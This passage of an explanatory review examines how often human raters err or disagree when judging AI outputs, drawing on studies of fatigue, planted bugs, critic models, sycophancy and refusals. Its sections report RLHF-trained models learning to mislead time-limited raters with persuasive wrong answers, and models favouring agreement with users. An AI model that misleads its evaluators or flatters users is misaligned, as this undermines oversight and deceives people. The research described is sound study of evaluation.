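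What counts as a contradiction also depends on how the two attempts are compared. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each one of seven labels, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the myths in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The second sequence of labels was much the same as the first but shifted by one step, so a simple count of changed labels would make the two readings look less alike than they were. The study had only one reader and used unusual texts, so it can't provide a rate for people who judge chatbots.

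Annotators may also change a label because they have become better at the task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) examined this possibility by comparing each annotator's earlier and later labels for the same texts, in which they had to identify techniques of social influence. If annotating does make people more competent, some of their reversals are corrections, but a project can't distinguish these from inconsistency without a reference label.

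### Fatigue, time pressure and drift

Raters may also gradually change how they judge as they get tired, rush or forget how they interpreted the guidelines. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured agreement on tweets that several annotators labeled for sentiment. Kappa was 0.98 when all the annotators labeled a tweet within the same minute, and about 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches took longer, with an average spread of over 20 days in the seventh, and agreement fell too.

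This pattern fits drift but doesn't establish it. The study compared different people, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind. The later batches may have contained harder tweets or had less committed annotators, and the researchers mention academic pressure. A kappa of 0.98 is also remarkably high for sentiment, and annotators who labeled a tweet in the same minute may have been talking to each other. The study found no relationship between annotation speed and agreement, which is some evidence against haste as the cause.

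Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long periods of stressful work could change which replies raters reward in preference comparisons. They offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from safety labeling and content moderation, and that preference datasets seldom record breaks, workload or what a rater has just read.

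Their main argument is that more labels would not remove such a bias. Suppose rested raters choose the warmer of two equally good replies half the time, and exhausted raters choose it 70% of the time. If exhausted raters supply a third of the labels, the warmer reply wins about 57% of comparisons, however many labels the project collects. This happens even if the raters don't influence each other, as long as many of them are exhausted and exhaustion pushes their choices in the same direction.

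Measuring how often raters contradict themselves would add little to a project's cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If raters reversed their judgments on 20% of those repeats, the margin of error for the overall reversal rate would be about 3.5 percentage points. The recommended minimum for each rater is only 15 to 20 repeats. With 20, the margin for one rater would be about 18 points, too wide to separate most consistent raters from inconsistent ones.

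## Error rates where the right answer is known

When a rater gives the same item two different labels, we may know that one is wrong, but not which. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving raters outputs whose correctness can be established without relying on the raters. These outputs may be programs that pass or fail a set of tests, answers that careful readers have already judged correct or incorrect, or summaries with a planted mistake.

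The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. The overall error rate depends on both, and on the share of outputs that are wrong.

Suppose that 30% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that raters miss 40% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the correct ones:

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
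|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Output is wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The raters gave 190 wrong verdicts out of 1,000, an error rate of 19%. Of the 750 outputs they accepted, 120 (16%) were wrong. Of the 250 they rejected, 70 (28%) were correct.

Stricter raters could have the same 19% error rate but accept fewer wrong outputs. If they accepted only 30 of the wrong outputs but rejected 160 of the correct ones, about 5% of the accepted outputs would be wrong instead of 16%. A developer who trains a model on accepted outputs would much prefer the stricter raters.

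The two rates also give a rough estimate of how often such raters would err on preference comparisons. Suppose a rater compares a correct reply with a wrong one, judges each separately, and picks at random if both seem right or both seem wrong. The chance of choosing the wrong reply is then the average of the two rates, or 25% in this example. Real raters may do better, because they can check the points on which the two replies contradict each other.

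### Stories and programs under a time limit

The most direct measurements come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. Raters judged outputs from each model before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced them.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a long story or article and argued for its answer. The raters were 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They saw the question, the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The reference label came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit.

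Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), which take most adults about 15 minutes to read. The raters had three minutes and used all of it, which was enough time to search the passage but not to read it.

In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem. They could write test cases and run the program on them. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

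The researchers started with 45 raters for the stories and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or believed whatever the model argued. The error rates therefore come from screened, paid raters who knew there was a right answer.

| Task and training | Error rate before | Error rate after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
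| Stories, trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters accepted 65.1% of the wrong story answers, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The paper's summary gives these increases in false acceptance as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. The relative increases are 59% and 62%.

Time pressure alone would not produce an error rate of 58.5%, because a rater who guesses by tossing a coin is wrong 50% of the time, however many of the answers are right. The arguments must have misled many raters.

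The false-acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, apparently about 100 in each comparison. If one person judged each output, each rate has a margin of error of about ten points. The two "before" rows for stories describe the same starting model on different questions, and their false-acceptance rates differ by almost six points. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the comparison.

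### How often the same raters rejected correct outputs

Wen and colleagues did not measure false rejections, but we can estimate their rate. The overall error rate is the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, weighted by the shares of outputs that were wrong and correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported that, before training, the story model was right about 52% of the time and the programming model about 35%. Using those shares, we estimate that raters rejected about 35% to 45% of the correct story answers and about 34% of the correct programs.

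These estimates assume that raters did as badly on the wrong outputs that the false-acceptance rates leave out as on those they include. They also depend on how the researchers counted "unsure" answers. Raters gave their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted only answers above 50% as approval. Answering "unsure" about a program therefore counted as rejecting it, which raises the false-rejection rate and lowers the false-acceptance rate.

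Before training, the raters seem to have accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones at broadly similar rates, so they were not simply gullible. People would make both mistakes at similar rates if they often could not tell which answers were right.

After the model's training, raters' approval rate for its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate by 14.4, though the programs were correct hardly any more often. Nearly all of the extra approvals must therefore have gone to wrong programs. In the first story comparison, approval rose by only 6.0 points while errors rose by 15.6. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, raters accepted more of the wrong answers and also rejected more of the right ones.

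### The same programs fooled different raters

The programming data also let us test the assumption, used in the earlier calculations of error from agreement, that raters err independently. Two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with the true answer. If raters erred independently, and equally often on every program, the correlation between two raters would have been 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The actual correlation was more than twice as high, so different raters tended to make the same mistakes.

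This makes agreement a poor guide to error. With a correlation of 0.63, two raters who approve programs equally often disagree on at most 18.5% of them. If no program fooled most raters, their error rate could not be higher than that. It was 31.3% before the training and 45.7% after. (If the researchers calculated the correlations from the five confidence levels rather than from yes-or-no verdicts, the comparison is only approximate.)

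The way raters checked programs helps explain why they made the same mistakes. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large numbers and long strings. The researchers copied this habit in training by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was easier to reject, because the rater could see an error in the code.

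### Did RLHF cause the increase?

Chandna and colleagues doubt that ordinary RLHF would have had this effect. They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. A language model used as a judge classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. For programs, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

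Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the story comparisons with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy. The original study's first author told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

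The criticism seems right about the cause. A model that can't find out the answer but is rewarded for a convincing argument can learn little except how to convince. If a developer gives both models the full text, false acceptance should increase less, or perhaps not at all. Wen and colleagues themselves found that models trained on correct answers, rather than on approval, misled raters far less.

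However, the criticism does not change what the raters did. They had the full passage, and they accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers even before RLHF. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. The "before" figures are therefore safer to cite for how often people with three or ten minutes accept a wrong output.

### Flaws planted in summaries

Raters with more time can still miss a flaw. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI had its raters criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The writers of some summaries had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect, and had recorded what it was.

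The other raters had no time limit. They were told to read as much of the text and take as much time as they needed to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Working alone, they found the planted flaw 27% of the time. When they could see up to eight criticisms written by a language model, they found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point gain is probably real, but the true gain could easily be 10 or 25 points.

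According to the paper's summary, raters with help found the planted flaws 50% more often, but going from 27% to 45% is an increase of two-thirds.

Raters working alone missed 73% of the planted flaws, but their false-acceptance rate may have been lower, because a rater who overlooked the planted flaw could still have marked the summary down for something else. The flaws were also meant to be hard to find, so raters would presumably catch more of the mistakes that models make by accident. Still, the result shows that careful raters can badly misjudge how thorough they have been.

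The people who wrote the traps also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms that raters wrote alone and 71% of those written with help, so the help hardly changed the share of false alarms. But raters with help wrote more criticisms overall. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which, given the acceptance rates, implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, an increase of roughly 70%.

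We should treat that increase with some caution, because people who planted one flaw in a summary may not readily accept that they made others. When raters had help, most of the criticisms they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15% of those, so the model's mistakes could easily become the raters' mistakes.

Raters working alone found something to criticize in ordinary model-written summaries 54% of the time. With help, they did so 78% of the time, and their average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had established which of these summaries were flawed, so we can't tell how many of the extra criticisms corrected a false acceptance. The experiment also gives no false-rejection rate, because every trap contained a flaw and the ordinary summaries had no reference label.

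### Bugs planted in code

OpenAI later ran a similar experiment with more experienced raters, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The raters were contractors from the group whose judgments were used to train ChatGPT, and they had a median of five years' experience in Python. They reviewed short programs that ChatGPT had written and to which other contractors had deliberately added bugs. They could run the code and look things up, and they took about 50 minutes per program.

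The contractors who planted the bugs had to check each one against a language model trained to criticize code, and were asked to keep only bugs that the model missed at least once in three attempts. Even so, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained to find bugs, both caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The paper shows the share caught by each in a chart, but gives only their order in the text.

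McAleese and colleagues suggest three reasons for the reviewers' poor results. The most important was that the reviewers wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. Some reviewers may have written short reviews because they stopped looking after finding a few problems. Better instructions or pay could partly fix this.

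In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT found a real bug but also made a needless criticism. The request was for a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-private". CriticGPT flagged this, but it also flagged that the function could open files only for reading, although the request had not mentioned writing.

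Models invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than human reviewers did. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, mostly because they deleted some of its comments. They raised more false alarms than people working alone but wrote more complete reviews.

False alarms are harder to count than caught bugs. Contractors judged both, and they agreed much more often on whether a review mentioned the planted bug, which they could see, than on whether it contained a trivial objection. They could therefore have counted an obscure but valid warning as an invented problem, or an invented problem as a valid warning.

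### Answers that a first rater called flawless

The same paper re-examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". CriticGPT checked a large number of them for problems, and when it reported one, another contractor read the answer with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time.

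The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and the 6% was not limited in that way. If CriticGPT objected to a quarter of all the answers, for example, 24% of that quarter would also be 6% of the total. The two figures therefore don't show that contractors miss 18% of serious problems, or that CriticGPT made them four times as good at finding them.

Neither check has a reference label. The second contractor may have been wrong, and contractors may accept a confident criticism too readily, as some MT-Bench raters may have done with GPT-4's arguments. Most of these answers did not involve code, so the result shows that people overlook serious problems in answers to many kinds of request, but it does not measure how often they do so.

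### Choosing the program that works

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a preference comparison. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked. They couldn't run the code. Every mistake is therefore both a false acceptance and a false rejection, and guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

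Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, until contractors struggled to tell the working program from the buggy one. Criticisms from an early version of the critic model did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic got only one attempt to find the bug.

This qualifies the results on planted bugs. A model's criticisms help when the model can find a problem that the rater can't. On the hardest programs, where a wrong label is most likely, neither could find the problem. Unlike the reviewers in the main experiment, the contractors couldn't run code, which put them at a disadvantage.

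### When researchers decide what is right

No test program can supply the reference label for questions about helpfulness or harm. Anthropic's researchers wrote a set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH) and decided which reply in each pair was better. The Electoral College exchange described earlier is one of these pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company used the set to check whether reward models trained on crowdworkers' choices preferred the replies its researchers had judged better.

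The commonly cited mean accuracy on this test is 75% for people and 86% for Anthropic's best reward model. The model could score higher without having better judgment than the people it learned from. The 75% is an average over individuals, whereas a reward model learns from many people's labels, and their individual mistakes partly cancel out. If three people who are each right 75% of the time err independently and take a majority vote, the vote is right 84% of the time. With five people, it is right 90% of the time. The reward model's 86% falls between the two.

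The 25% error rate is also weaker evidence of mistakes than the error rates for programs. When one response is more helpful and the other more cautious, a rater who disagrees with Anthropic's researchers may just have a different view, as in OpenAI's comparisons between raters and researchers.

### Answering a question is not judging an answer

People often cite another test, GPQA, as evidence that humans can no longer check what models write. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts, with four options each, so guessing would give 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, people who had or were working toward a doctorate in the field got 65% of the questions right, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34%,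 although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web.

McAleese and colleagues point to models' strong results on doctoral-level science questions as a sign that typical people can't reliably evaluate the models' output without help. That may be true, but GPQA doesn't test it directly, because the people who took it had to find the answer themselves. A rater sees an answer, usually with an explanation, and has to decide whether to believe it.

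Judging can be much easier than answering. Finding the numbers that satisfy an equation may take an hour, but checking them takes only a moment. However, a fluent explanation may persuade a rater to accept a wrong answer when they would have worked out the right one alone. In the first story comparison, raters made more mistakes about the trained model's answers than they would have by tossing a coin.

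To see how the two tasks differ, suppose that experts check a model's GPQA answers by answering each question themselves and accepting the model's answer only if it matches their own:

- When the model is right, the experts reject its answer whenever they are wrong themselves, which is 35% of the time.
- When the model is wrong, the experts accept its answer only if they happen to choose the same wrong option. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, that is about 12% of the time.

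For people from other fields, the rates would be 66% and 22%. Raters who work this way err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while those who read persuasive arguments about stories came to err mostly by accepting wrong ones.

If the model were right on 90% of the questions, the experts' verdicts would be wrong about 33% of the time, while a rater who accepted every answer would be wrong only 10% of the time. Independent expert answers are therefore useful for checking a weak model, but as labels for a strong one they would do more harm than good unless the experts also investigated their disagreements with the model.

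Researchers who want harder questions often use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. It can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong, because a question qualified only if both of the experts who checked it had answered correctly and most of the other people had not. (Some of the remaining errors in GPQA may also lie in its answer key.)

### Errors in labels for single steps

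Raters can also label a solution one step at a time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used this method to train reward models for mathematics at OpenAI, and released about 800,000 step labels as the PRM800K dataset. Raters marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for instance valid but unhelpful.

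In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A model uses *x* for the numerator, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and turns this into 5x = 6x − 14. Anyone who knows algebra can check each step, and the rater's screen showed the correct final answer, 14.

Single steps are easier to check than whole solutions, but there are more of them to mislabel. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution. If raters mislabel 2% of steps, independently of each other, about a fifth of the solutions will contain at least one wrong label. This matters because the reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct, so wrongly assigning a low probability to one step can give a good solution a low score.

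The raters also had unusually difficult solutions to judge, because OpenAI mostly showed them solutions that its best reward model had scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer. These solutions allow a partial check on the raters. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so a rater who marks every step as positive has made a false acceptance. The check is imperfect because automatic grading sometimes marks a correct final answer as wrong. It also misses cases where a rater knows from the final answer that there must be a mistake but blames the wrong step.

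Some later audits of step labels looked at labels from language models rather than from people, and for tasks other than mathematics:

- In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers inspected 450 automatic labels for steps in writing software tests and corrected 46 of them, or 10.2%.
- In *PRO-Step* (2026), the research team labeled steps in 50 attempts to answer questions by searching for information, and agreed with a language model's labels 84% of the time.

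Both audits treat the human label as correct and count every disagreement as a machine error, so they can't show how often the people were wrong. A person checking an existing label may also tend to leave it unchanged, which would make the 10.2% too low.

*PRO-Step* also compared its labels with those of a more capable model, and the results suggest that labels are least reliable for reasoning steps. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for reasoning. The researchers attributed the low agreement on reasoning to the labeler having to decide whether a step added anything both new and useful. PRM800K's raters faced a milder version of this problem when they had to decide whether a valid step was also "reasonable". A rater can use algebra to check that 5x = 6x − 14 follows from the previous line, but not to decide whether it was a sensible next step.

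### What these rates can tell us about newer models

None of the human error rates in this section comes from judgments of a model released in 2025 or 2026. Wen and colleagues used small models based on 2023 releases, and OpenAI's experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. These rates can't simply be applied to newer models, because as models improve, fewer of their outputs are wrong and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to find.

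Suppose a newer model gets 5% of its outputs wrong instead of 30%, but raters now miss 70% of the wrong outputs instead of 40% and still reject 10% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 outputs, raters would accept 35 wrong ones and reject 95 correct ones. Their error rate would fall from 19% to 13%, and about 4% of the outputs they accepted would be wrong. But of the 110 outputs they rejected, 95 would be correct.

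The labels would score better on most measures, yet nearly nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. Training a model on them would mostly teach it to avoid outputs that raters had wrongly rejected. Measuring false rejection therefore becomes more important as models improve, but experiments so far have concentrated on false acceptance.

False acceptance also gets harder to measure. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 wrong ones, and an estimate of how many of those raters accept has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers can plant mistakes to get more wrong outputs, but planted mistakes differ from natural ones. The bugs that contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe, and harder for people to spot, than the bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code. The caught bugs are also an unrepresentative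 sample of natural mistakes, because they exclude every bug that the first rater missed.

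## Which outputs raters misjudge or split on

A rater who can't tell whether a program works may still see at once that a reply is in the wrong language. Average rates of agreement and error don't show these differences. If the people running a project knew which outputs raters were likely to misjudge or disagree on, they could send those to extra raters or experts and save money on the rest.

### Close pairs

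One common explanation is that raters disagree mostly on near-ties, where the choice hardly matters. This fits OpenAI's data on summaries, in which agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 85% on the easiest.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a related idea on HelpSteer3-Preference, where raters mark how strongly they prefer a reply on a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers set one rater's vote aside, checked that the other raters all preferred the same reply, and looked at whether the missing vote went the same way:

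| Average strength of the other raters' preference | Held-out votes | Held-out rater prefers the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

All 118 dissenting votes went against a weak preference. The counts are consistent with three raters per pair. If so, the raters split two to one on 118 of 2,467 pairs and were unanimous on the rest. Two raters picked at random would then agree 97% of the time, far above the 72% to 77% typical of early preference data.

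NVIDIA's filtering probably explains most of this, because keeping only the three raters who agreed most on each item removes the votes that contradict a strong preference. The absence of any dissent in 3,929 votes looks more like a result of the filter than of human judgment. The audit does support Khorasani and colleagues' narrower claim that weak preferences are harder to reproduce than strong ones.

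Data that still contains the dissenters is less kind to the near-tie explanation. Of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues count as diverging, about 28% in MultiPref and 63% in HelpSteer2 had raters with strong preferences in opposite directions. Those raters did not think the replies were close. (The true shares are lower among all disagreements, because the definition leaves out pairs on which nobody felt strongly.)

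Jha reports what looks like further evidence against near-ties as the cause of disagreement. Experts' and crowdworkers' labels differ on 48.1% of the MultiPref comparisons where the two models are closest in quality, 50.3% of those in the middle group, and 51.4% of those where the gap is widest. If near-ties caused the disagreement, we might expect it to fall as the gap grows.

But a gap between two models is an average over many prompts, so we can't infer much from it about any one pair of replies. Suppose the difference in quality between two models' replies follows a bell curve across prompts, and a pair is a near-tie when that difference is under a quarter of a standard deviation. If the models are equally good, 20% of pairs are near-ties. If one model writes the better reply 69% of the time, 17% are. So even if near-ties caused all of the disagreement, the disagreement rate could be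 similar across Jha's three groups. In MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with human raters did rise with the gap between models, probably because some of those gaps were much wider.

The flat rates may also be largely due to a tie-breaking rule. They average 49.9%, close to the 49.8% that one of Jha's rules for split groups gives for the whole dataset. The rate is 23.6% on the items that need no rule.

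Raters seem to find bad replies easier to judge than good ones. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had 15 people score answers from 31 models to 90 questions about Korean culture. Two people scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a scoring guide and a reference answer. Their scores matched 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by at least two points 17.1% of the time. Agreement was highest on answers that scored 1 and fell steadily as scores rose to 5.

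Many of the bad answers had obvious flaws. In a sample of roughly 15% of the data, 149 answers contained non-Korean text, including one about low birth rates that kept switching to English mid-sentence. Raters may agree more on bad answers partly because two raters are more likely to match by chance on a score they both use a lot, and small models trained mostly on English probably earned many 1s. But one serious flaw is also enough to make an answer bad, while raters of good answers have to weigh several virtues against each other. If that holds in general, agreement should fall as models stop making obvious mistakes.

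### Factual mistakes and a confident tone

False statements are much easier to miss than stray English. For the same study, one annotator planted errors in 88 highly rated answers, for example by changing the start of Japanese colonial rule in Korea from 1910 to 1110. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. All three recognized 54 of the alterations as false, and Son and colleagues dropped the other 34, or 39%.

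The average reviewer missed between 13% of the errors, if only one reviewer missed each dropped error, and 39%, if all three did. Some alterations may not have made the passage clearly false. These reviewers had an easier job than ordinary raters, who have to find the doubtful passage before they can judge it.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a reply's tone affects how many mistakes raters notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers from Prolific mark the errors in the replies. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

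Crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for confident replies and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also marked more errors in the cautious replies than in replies written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers had designed the experiment and knew what they expected to find, so their labels are not an ideal reference. But a second test in the same paper needs no expert labels. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a reply that the model had written for a different request, which made the reply irrelevant but no less factual. Raters correctly marked it down for relevance, but also rated it as less factual and more self-contradictory. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let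 it influence their answers to the specific questions.

Raters agreed least about factual errors (AC1 of 0.64) and most about refusals (0.94). If raters flagged a quarter of the replies for factual errors, for instance, an AC1 of 0.64 would correspond to 78% raw agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.40.

When a separate group scored the same replies for overall quality, even the factual errors that raters had noticed didn't lower the score much, and a refusal lowered it far more. In the experiment on tone, quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a reply sounded. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good replies may sound more confident. But a reward model trained on such scores will learn the association either way.

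### Replies that agree with the user

Raters may also favor replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues ran a regression on the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's data to estimate the effect of each feature of a reply with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply a rater chose. Raters also favored truthful replies, other things being equal.

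Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to score how far each reply agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model's verdicts on whether a reply's agreement was inappropriate matched human experts' verdicts about 92% of the time. The researchers applied this method to Anthropic's data, to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

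| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agrees more with the user | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

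When one reply agreed with the user more than the other did, raters chose it 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In Anthropic's data, this preference was weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones.

Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, preferred agreement most strongly where the user's moral claim was invalid, which doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that the effect is concentrated where agreement is appropriate. The 23.4-point gap could come from little more than 100 comparisons, which would give it a margin of error of about 14 points, but even a 9-point gap would be concerning. One possible reason for the difference is that Arena voters judge replies to their own claims. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged replies to messages they had written, but they wrote them as paid work, so they probably had less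 of a stake in being right.

As the stakes of a claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena voters but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers.

The 2023 study held other features of the replies fixed, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not, so their agreeable replies may also have been clearer or more detailed. The two studies are compatible. Raters somewhat favor agreement, and how often this makes them choose wrongly depends on how often users are wrong and on who the raters are.

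### Length, format and reputation

Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that raters tend to favor long replies, but add that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Length differences played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For formatting, such as lists and headings, the shares were 20% and 32%. In the Korean study, higher-scoring answers were only slightly longer.

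A bias that raters share needs a different remedy from a split in their preferences. A model will learn to pad its answers if nearly all raters favor the longer reply regardless of quality, but not if half prefer long replies and half prefer short ones.

The way a model is described can also affect people's opinion of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each completed three tasks with one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They first saw a page that described the model accurately, presented it as a stronger one, or presented it as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who were told it was stronger rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those told it was weaker. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close.

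The description had no effect on the quality of the work that people and models produced together. Whether the model had met people's expectations and how confident they felt working with it predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of the work did not.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, may measure raters' expectations at least as much as the models themselves. That conclusion goes well beyond their experiment, which used questionnaires about a single model that people could identify. Raters who compare two unlabeled replies can't rely on a model's reputation. The finding applies better to thumbs-up ratings in a chat product, where users know which model they are rating.

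### Vague requests and refusals

Zhang and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to find out why raters diverge. They read diverging pairs from both datasets and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories:

| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift? | 38% | 44% |
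| Format | Comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| The model's capabilities | A sum in scrambled type | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
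| Both replies refuse | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | A wrong algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because many pairs have more than one cause.

The request involving PostgreSQL, a database program, shows how unclear wording can split careful raters. One reply described itself as a robust and scalable server. The other printed the real program's command prompt and asked what to do next. A rater who thinks the user wants a simulation will prefer the second reply, while one who expects a role-play character may prefer the first. A follow-up question to the user would settle what they meant, but adding more raters wouldn't.

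The high rate of disagreement when both replies refuse is more surprising. Raters may agree that the model shouldn't comply but disagree about how it should decline. For the question with a prejudiced premise, one reply discussed privilege and oppression in general, and the other corrected the premise directly.

In the table, raters seem to split only rarely over whether a model should comply or refuse, but they may disagree especially sharply when they do. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how raters' scores would spread, and used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read these prompts and found that 21 involved one model complying while another refused, and 8 were underspecified. The selection method favored such comply-or-refuse splits because it looked for replies likely to get both the lowest and the highest score.

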